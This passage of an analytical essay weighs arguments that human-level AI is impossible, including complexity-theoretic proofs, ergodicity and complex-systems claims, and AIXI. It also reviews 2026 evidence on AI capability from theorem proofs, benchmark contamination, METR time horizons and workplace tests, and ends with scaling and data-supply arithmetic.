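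They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages that no real engineer has. Ingenia can collect perfect examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Any method of machine learning is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program *A*, below some maximum length, that imitates people slightly better than chance:

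$$P\big(A(s)\ \text{is human-like}\big) \ge \frac{h}{b} + \varepsilon$$

Here *s* is a situation drawn from the source of examples, 𝒟, and *A*(*s*) is the program's response. Of the *b* possible behaviours, *h* are ones a person might show in that situation. If 5 behaviours out of 100 would be human-like, a random guess succeeds 5 percent of the time, and the program has to beat that by a small margin ε. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, though not exponentially fast. Ingenia is also allowed to fail most of the time.

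Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable by linking it to a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings of bits, each string labelled 0 or 1, and must determine whether a short, fast program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions in the field.

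Suppose there were a fast method for Ingenia. The solver could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method several times, and test the best resulting program on fresh strings. Whether the program beat chance would show whether the labels were predictable. Perfect-vs-Chance would then be easy, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so there cannot be a fast method for Ingenia. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human until someone tests it rigorously. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest accuse the field of a history of confusing its artefacts with minds.

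*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) traces a gap in the proof to the symbol 𝒟. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, 𝒟 stands for human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any source of examples that a computer can sample efficiently. No method could learn some of these sources, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which engineers design to look random. Human behaviour is far more orderly. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof establishes only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

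Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by applying it to photographs. If the proof worked for human behaviour, it would also show that no program can learn to sort the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, or even to tell light images from dark ones. Neural networks have been sorting ImageNet pictures since 2012. A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases that matter. For example, no known method can quickly decide, for every long list of logical conditions, whether all the conditions can be satisfied together, but the task is easy when each condition involves only two variables.

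Someone might defend the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results look random. Guerzhoy doubts they can do this in their heads, because human working memory is small. They can do more with pen and paper, but then the training data could include the written steps, which may make the learning much easier. If the engineer is not allowed to see the steps, the task can become as unreasonable as predicting coded messages without the key.

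Children are some evidence that human behaviour is learnable, though Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that it is. A child learns to behave like the people around it from a limited number of examples, and on van Rooij and colleagues' own assumptions, the child's brain does this by computing. So at least one kind of learner can learn human behaviour, given the right inborn tendencies. The theorem leaves open whether engineers can find tendencies that work as well.

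### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith make the most ambitious recent argument that a machine cannot match the human mind. They first made it in a 2022 book, and their October 2026 essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, replies to objections. As strict materialists, they agree that the brain is a physical system, but they claim that nobody can obtain the mathematical model that a human-level machine would need.

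Landgrebe and Smith reason that computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. The brain is a complex system, and so are its natural and social surroundings. In a complex system the parts depend on one another, behaviour depends on context and history, and the system does not settle into equilibrium. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program can reproduce what these systems do, however fast the computer.

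The formal core of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. If one person rolls a fair die a million times, and a million people each roll one once, both averages will be close to 3.5. In symbols:

$$\frac{f(x_1) + f(x_2) + \dots + f(x_n)}{n} \longrightarrow E[f]$$

Here *x*₁, *x*₂, … are the successive states of the system, and *f* is whatever one measures. As the number of steps *n* grows, the average along a single history, on the left, approaches the average over all possible states, on the right. An equivalent definition is that the possible states do not divide into separate regions that the system can never leave. If they did, a history that began in one region would contain no information about the others.

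Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case with a gamble they take from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Someone who starts with $100 has four equally likely results after two rounds:

| First toss | Second toss | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | $225 |
| Win | Lose | $90 |
| Lose | Win | $90 |
| Lose | Lose | $36 |

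The average is $110.25, yet three of the four players have lost money. The average factor per round is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, which looks like growth of 5 percent. But over a long game a typical player wins about half the time. One win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or about 0.949 per round (the square root of 0.9), so the typical player loses about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds the average wealth is about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average, which makes it a very bad guide to what will happen to any one player.

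The step from gambling to AI goes through the theory of machine learning. During training, a program reduces its average error on a set of examples:

$$\text{training error} = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Here *f* is the program, *x*₁ is the first of *n* inputs, *y*₁ is the correct answer to it, and ℓ measures how far the program's answer is from the correct one. The user cares about the expected error on future cases. A small error in training guarantees a small error in use only if both sets of cases come from the same fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution in use will always differ from the one in training, and no sample of past behaviour can be adequate.

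That step does not follow, because the gamble's rules never change even though it is non-ergodic. A program that studied the records of ten thousand players would learn the two factors and their odds, which would also hold for the next player. It could even work out a profitable strategy, such as staking only a quarter of the player's wealth each round. That multiplies the wealth by 1.125 after a win and 0.9 after a loss, for a typical gain of about 0.6 percent a round. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such a simple example does not carry over to real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns. Their argument therefore depends on that lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity alone does not establish.

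A machine could also succeed without a guarantee that it will. Nobody can guarantee that a doctor trained in one decade will treat the next decade's diseases well, but many do.

### Neural networks and the simulated brain

Landgrebe and Smith also reply to two theoretical arguments for AGI. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. The argument is that if intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what they do, some network must be able to reproduce it.

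They find three limits on the theorem. It shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will ever find it. It covers fixed functions with a bounded range of inputs, whereas new kinds of situation keep arising in nature. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that a complex system has one.

The point about training is right, and it means the theorem cannot show that AGI is feasible. The other two points are weaker. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, but the function can include their history in its input, much as a chatbot takes in the earlier conversation. A person's inputs are also bounded, because the senses can deliver only so much information in a finite lifetime.

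They also address the argument from physics. They point out that the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is a conjecture, and deny that modern physics supports it. A simulation would also need the equations and starting state for about 10²⁶ interacting particles, and for the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could make the measurements. Even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one possible history and could not predict an open environment.

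Landgrebe and Smith's best point is about measurement, and it is a good reason not to expect anyone to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle. But the difficulty is practical. They say they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known, and that their view is compatible with simulation in principle. The argument from physics therefore stands, since it only concerned possibility in principle. Their objection that a simulation follows only a single history fails, because a living person also follows only one history and cannot predict an open environment. A simulation with the same limits would have human-level intelligence.

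### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

All this matters only if a machine has to copy the brain to match it. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of Landgrebe and Smith's original book, identified this as one of the book's central premises. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that emulating the human neurocognitive system in software is the only way to engineer intelligence comparable to that of people.

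Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, distinguishes emulation from simulation. An emulation does a task in the same way as the original, while a simulation only has to produce the same results. For example, one program can sort a list by swapping neighbours and another by repeatedly splitting it in half, and both produce the same sorted list. Most AI researchers aim for simulation. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith argue like someone who believes that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder, and that no ladder can be long enough.

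The distinction is also a reply to the book's claim that any approximate model of a complex system must fail because its errors grow exponentially. Growing errors are a serious problem for predicting what a particular person will say next week, but they need not reduce a model's ability. Identical twins soon diverge in what they think and do, and neither becomes less intelligent as a result. As Rapaport notes, people vary, and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

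Rapaport also objects to the word "impossible", because not knowing how to model complex systems adequately doesn't prove that nobody ever could. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith's book mentions this as an example of mathematical impossibility but offers no comparable proof of its own. It relies partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He also notes that Stefan Thurner and colleagues, whose textbook on complex systems Landgrebe and Smith cite, think such systems are algorithmic.

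The 2026 essay does not fill this gap. Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not think the human mind can create the necessary mathematics, either directly or with machine learning. They may be right, but this is a forecast about what future mathematicians will be able to do.

### How people cope

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even a machine that does not copy the brain has to act in a complex, non-ergodic world, which they think no program could model adequately. People live in the same world, but according to the essay, the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as this capacity.

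Hundreds of millions of years of evolution and about two decades of growing up prepare people for the world, but they still often fail when conditions change. Drivers from warm countries skid on their first icy road, and investors who have known only rising markets lose their savings in a crash. Rapaport answers that people too must act on partial models of the world, because anyone who attended to everything would never act.

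He applies the same point to the standard machines have to meet. In the book, Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars with the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers aren't that reliable, so the relevant comparison is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. Landgrebe and Smith also say that machines with inadequate models will miss puns and respond to an emergency with a routine question, but people sometimes do both.

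The most serious problem for their position is that the brain, which they agree is a physical system, copes with a non-ergodic world without an accurate model of it. To keep their conclusion, they would have to identify something that lets the brain manage with a poor model and that no machine could have. They suggest one candidate, a practical intelligence that works below the level of consciousness and dominates human behaviour. They argue that machines can never acquire it because the relevant training data could not exist. This resembles Dreyfus's view of skill and has a similar weakness. A robot can produce such data by trying to pick up a cup and recording the movements of its joints, the pressure on its fingers and whether the cup fell. It can then learn from the record, though perhaps slowly.

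### An ideal agent in a non-ergodic world

AIXI is the idealised agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's intelligence scale. Standard machine learning often assumes a fixed distribution or an ergodic environment, but Genewein and colleagues point out that the guarantees for AIXI require only that some program could generate the environment.

AIXI initially gives simpler hypotheses about the world more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of description. After each observation, it raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the weight of the others. It explores when new information is likely to increase later reward, and stops exploring once it has learned enough.

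AIXI treats a change in the rules as another hypothesis. Suppose "the rules change on day 1,000" takes 20 more bits to describe than "the rules stay the same". It then starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. If the rules do change, and each new observation is certain under the new rules but has only an even chance under the old ones, each observation doubles the relative weight of the new rules. After 20 observations the two hypotheses have equal weight, and soon afterwards AIXI acts almost entirely on the new one. AIXI therefore doesn't need the future to resemble the past in the sense that Landgrebe and Smith require.

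AIXI's guarantee is that no agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged across all computable environments, weighted by their simplicity. It can still do badly in a particular environment. If an agent has to choose between two identical doors and one opens onto a fatal drop, greater intelligence doesn't make the choice safer, and a person would do no better than AIXI.

AIXI therefore shows that an agent could in principle act intelligently in a non-ergodic world, though not that anyone can build one, because AIXI is uncomputable. Landgrebe and Smith could also question whether the real world is computable, but that would be hard to reconcile with their statement that they do not claim complex dynamics are uncomputable once known. Their remaining objection is that real machines have limited time and data, which is also true of people.

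### New sequences and new theorems

Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with fresh material will show that AI systems cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". A token is a word or part of a word. Taken literally, the prediction fails in everyday use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber those in any training set. Almost any paragraph that someone types into a chatbot is absent from its training material, yet chatbots routinely answer such paragraphs.

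Recent mathematics also counts against a more charitable reading, that machines cannot cope when the answer requires a new idea. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results from 2026 includes a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Nobody had found a proof before, so the training material cannot have contained one. Landgrebe and Smith cite a 2025 study of reasoning models, but a weakness in those models does not show what later ones can do.

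Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, so it belongs with the orderly systems they agree machines can handle. The distinction is fair, since a program might prove a famous conjecture and still misjudge a negotiation in which the other side keeps changing its mind. The new theorems refute the claim about unfamiliar sequences, but people have to test machines in settings where the rules shift to find out how they cope. Landgrebe and Smith also cite audits that found serious flaws in popular AI benchmarks, though they accept that a faulty test cannot show that the ability it was meant to measure is impossible.

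## Has AI already reached human level?

If human-level AI is possible in principle, it may already exist. Whether it existed in December 2026 depends on which people AI has to match and at which tasks.

| Standard | Has AI reached it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A median adult on most cognitive tasks | Arguably, for tasks done in text | Models write, translate and calculate better than most adults, but misread simple pictures |
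| An expert | In mathematics and some programming, but not generally | AI has helped prove theorems that had defeated every mathematician, but is weaker where the work needs judgement |
| Most paid cognitive work | No | The best models fell short of an employee's standard on real tasks |
| Learning new tasks as people do | Not shown | Models have done badly at games without instructions and keep little of what they learn on the job |

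### New theorems

The best evidence for expert-level AI comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed this hypothesis in 1859, and it tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a simple estimate. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. On 21 November independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed the proof.

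Alpöge did a good deal of the thinking. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he began in a simpler area of mathematics and steered the work towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof therefore doesn't show that Claude could have succeeded alone. It is also very hard to learn from, whereas a mathematician who proves a theorem can usually explain to colleagues why it is true. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

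In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods, given a standard assumption of computer science. In his post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

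AI also does the tedious part of mathematics quickly. In September OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and translated it into Lean in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that the translation would take 132,800 hours of human work, or about 66 years for one person. The estimate assumes 800 hours a page, which is a guess, but even a tenth of the total would take one person more than six years.

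Test scores have risen just as steeply. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 percent when it came out in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026.

That doesn't mean AI became twenty times better at mathematics in fourteen months. As the essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out, a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because a small increase in score may require a huge gain in ability or almost none.

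### Contaminated and faulty tests

A high score can also come from memorization. If a test and its answers are in a model's training text, which researchers call contamination, the model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Landgrebe and Smith, who think AGI is impossible, rely heavily on contamination when they dismiss the evidence from benchmarks.

One example is an experiment by Deng and colleagues, who hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked commercial models to guess it. Some models could. A clever student who has never seen an exam might work out the right answer, but could hardly know which wrong answers the examiner had written.

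Tests can also be unfair to AI. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real projects, and for a time AI companies quoted their scores on it with almost every new model. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop doing so. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of the 138. Some of the tests rejected programs that worked. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

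These faults push the score in opposite directions, so the best score, 80 percent, could have been too high or too low. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the set, so 80 percent may have been close to the highest score possible without memorised solutions. Memorised solutions, however, inflated models' scores.

Researchers at Scale AI had already released a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, in September 2025. They built it partly from private code to keep the problems out of training data. Leading models scored about 23 percent on it at release, while comparable models scored more than 70 percent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gap arose partly because the new problems were longer and harder, but they still conclude that models do well on benchmarks because their training data contain many of the test items.

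New proofs are the clearest counterexample, since no model could have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had one. The training data contained a lot of earlier mathematics, but so do the libraries that human mathematicians use. Fluent prose also can't sway a proof checker, as it can the people and AI models who grade some other tests. If someone had mistranslated the hypothesis into Lean, the computer would have checked the wrong theorem. But the statement, unlike the proof, is short enough for experts to read, and the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the result as a proof of Riemann's original conjecture.

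The objection applies more strongly to FrontierMath, because OpenAI funded much of the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems. But Epoch withheld others, and a model that gets almost everything right must have solved most of those too.

The proofs are weak evidence of how well AI can do work that can't be checked automatically. Mathematics suits AI training unusually well, because a computer can check millions of attempts and reward the correct ones.

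### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures AI by how long its tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They paid skilled professionals to carry out tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and timed them. They then gave the same tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

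$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, β measures how sharply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the agent would succeed at 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. The horizon uses human time as a measure of how hard a task is, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

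| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The latest figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time as about 3.6 months. In early 2025, METR estimated the average since 2019 at about seven months.

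Estimates of individual time horizons are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a margin of error of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The range is wide because METR then had few tasks that long and often had to guess how much time people would need. The trend is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blog post by ErnestScribbler, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but none of the variations tested changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent.

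Some tenfold gains in time horizon are easier than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for an AI as tasks that take them thirty. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress less impressive than it looked, but not the recent progress, which has been at horizons longer than thirty minutes.

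An agent with a horizon of a week can't replace an employee for a week. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who know nothing about the project. An experienced employee might do the same task much faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. A 50% success rate is also far below what an employer would accept from staff.

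*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates how much difference this makes by comparing METR-style time horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own researchers give to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from each model's scores on other tests, but the direction of the gap is consistent with METR's own warnings.

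The November update also included tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that they designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

### Paid work

On an economic definition, AI has reached human level when it can do most paid cognitive work at least as well as people, even if employers have not yet given it that work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses a definition of this kind.

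AI can already do some very large jobs. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI converted Bun, a software tool with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Translating code is unusually well suited to AI because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do.

AI models have done less well at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Those tasks come from a single research group, but a broader test had a similar result. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested popular models on job tasks from more than 50 industries, and the models scored below 25 percent, according to *‘Far from human level’*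 (The College Fix, 2026). That report dates from July, so it is weak evidence about models released since.

AI can still be useful at work despite both results. A model that fails to produce an acceptable report may still find the sources, make the charts and draft most of the text. A person who would otherwise have spent a day on the report might then need only an hour to correct it, though those corrections are the part of the job that the model can't do.

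### Questions that are easy for people

Models also fail at tasks that need no expertise. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, arranged in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

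The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit only if a model was right every time, across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 86 percent, and the weakest models did far worse. Almost every model could get the right answer at least once in several tries. Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure this best-case performance and hide the level of performance a user can rely on.

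Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. A person counting mugs in hundreds of pictures would sometimes miscount too. Kelly and colleagues also picked their starting questions from ones that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the exam exaggerates how often AI fails at easy questions in general.

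Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Random slips would be as likely in arithmetic as in reading a photograph, so these errors point to a specific weakness in visual perception that a median adult does not have.

Researchers have thus measured jagged ability, and it also shows up in comparisons between the leading models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics on Epoch's indexes but trailed its rival Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The gap between them was only a few points, much smaller than the gap between either model's mathematical and visual ability.

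### Unfamiliar games and lasting memory

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules by pressing buttons and watching what happens. People could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored below 1 percent. The scoring penalises wasted moves, so a model that found a solution only after hundreds of attempts earned very little. The models of December 2026 are several generations newer, so the March scores are a poor guide to how they would do.

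Games like these test learning over minutes, but most jobs also need continual learning, which builds up over months. An employee who started in January knows by June which customers complain and which figures in the accounts to distrust. The numbers inside a language model normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can pick up a new rule during a conversation, but the rule is gone in the next one unless the model or its user has saved a note. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's address, but less well for skills, just as reading advice on riding a bicycle is a poor substitute for practice.

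### The dispute over whether AGI is here

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to answer this question with a single score in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a higher standard than the median adult. Their test gives equal weight to ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 out of 10 for vision and zero for storing new long-term memories.

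The equal weights are arbitrary, and different weights would give a different total. Because each ability has a maximum, the score also excludes anything beyond the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a later model that proved the Riemann hypothesis by itself would gain no points for it. This is reasonable in a test of whether AI has every human ability, since brilliance in one can't make up for the lack of another. But it means the theorems of 2026 did not bring AI any closer to AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

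Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, reached the opposite conclusion in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They argue that people hold AI to a standard that no person meets. Nobody is an expert in every field, and everyone makes mistakes, yet we don't doubt that people have general intelligence. They also cite the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. In a 2025 experiment with five-minute conversations, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the real people.

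Gary Marcus was among those who objected. He argued that a statistical approximation of human answers is not general intelligence. No AI performance could refute this argument, or Floridi's view that AI acts without understanding. A stronger objection is that five minutes of conversation test very little of what people can do. For example, a judge can't find out in that time whether the other party could learn a job.

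Chen and colleagues are right that AI need not be good at everything. But its most important gaps are in things nearly every adult can do, such as seeing what is in a picture and remembering last week. Such a gap can limit what someone can do without making them unintelligent. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and for the rest of his life he could form almost no new memories of events or facts. His IQ stayed above average, and nobody who talked to him would have denied that he was intelligent. But he could not have held most jobs, because he would have had to start afresh each morning.

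## Can present methods supply what is still missing?

Genewein and colleagues still list three abilities as weak in current models: lasting memory, robust planning, and work that involves very long stretches of text or other material. Whether present methods can fill such gaps is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which splits it into two questions. One is whether models will keep improving as developers add compute and data. The other is whether models of this kind could ever reach general intelligence, however much they improved. The answers can differ, because models could keep improving without ever becoming generally intelligent.

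### How current systems are made

Developers build a leading model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict human-written text. This gives it broad knowledge and fluent language, but a model that has only learned to continue text may follow a question with more questions.

The later stages of training often use reinforcement learning, for example to reward a model for writing programs that pass an automatic test. Genewein and colleagues report that these stages have started to need as much compute as pretraining, or more.

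A trained model can still do better by using more computation when it answers, which researchers call test-time compute. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce several answers and pick the best. Developers also connect it to software that lets it search the web, run programs and keep notes.

This recipe helps explain the three weaknesses. Memory is weak because the model's numbers stay fixed after training. If developers simply kept training it on each day's work, the new lessons would tend to overwrite old ones. Long documents take a lot of computation because the transformer, the standard design for language models, compares every token with the ones before it, so ten times as much text needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Planning is weak because much of the training material records what people wrote, not what happened when the model acted.

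Researchers are working on all three. Some are building designs whose computing requirements grow only in proportion to the length of the text, and others are giving models a searchable store of memories. Genewein and colleagues call such additions evolutions of the present method, and reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture. They describe a fairly broad consensus that the standard method will not produce AGI without additions. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to call a language model with these additions an improved version or a new method.

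### The arithmetic of scaling

The case for scaling starts from three trends in Genewein and colleagues' report. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much calculation, investment in computing hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the calculation needed for a given result to about a third. Together they give the growth in effective compute:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

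Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold a year, which over a decade would be a factor of ten billion.

The hardware figure is the most secure of the three, because it has held for about six decades. The investment figure has held for only one, and depends on what investors are willing to spend. To measure algorithms, researchers take an old result, such as the image-recognition score of a famous 2012 network, and work out how much less calculation a newer method needs to match it. Estimates run from three to six times a year, but a method that reaches an old result cheaply may help much less with a new one. Errors in the three factors multiply, so modest changes make an enormous difference within five years:

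| Assumption | Hardware × investment × algorithms | Growth per year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 | 11.25 | 180,000-fold |
| Algorithms improve at the higher estimate | 1.5 × 2.5 × 6 | 22.5 | 5.8 million-fold |
| Chips stop improving | 1 × 2.5 × 3 | 7.5 | 24,000-fold |
| Investment stops growing | 1.5 × 1 × 3 | 4.5 | 1,800-fold |
| Only algorithms improve | 1 × 1 × 3 | 3 | 243-fold |

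More effective compute need not bring proportionately more ability. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, but very slowly:

$$L(C) \approx \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token, *C* is the compute used to train it, and *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of only 11 percent.

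A small reduction in error can still make a big difference to what a model can do. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it will finish the job without a mistake only 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed 82 percent of the time. A test that scores only the finished job would show a sudden leap, even if the model had improved steadily. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2023 that many apparent leaps in ability disappeared when they used a smoother score.

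METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how ability grows with compute. Until early 2025 they doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. If effective compute was growing tenfold a year, each tenfold increase corresponded to tasks roughly three times as long. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold a year, so ability by this measure has lately grown about as fast as the estimate for effective compute. But effective compute may have grown faster than estimated.

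### Running out of text

Human-written text is the most obvious shortage. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers get the best results by increasing model size and training text in equal proportion. Compute is roughly proportional to size multiplied by text, so a developer with four times the compute needs about twice the text. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so training text would have to double every year, faster than people can write it. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models would use up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032.

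The shortage has arrived at about the predicted time. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, summarises the latest report from a Stanford study that assesses AI every five years. The study's panel found that scaling is running into limits of data and compute, and that the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and test-time compute.

The obvious substitute for human writing is text that models write themselves. If developers train each model on the unfiltered output of the previous one, quality tends to decline. But a model can also spend a long time on a problem and then train only on its best answers. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way, by playing against itself without any human games.

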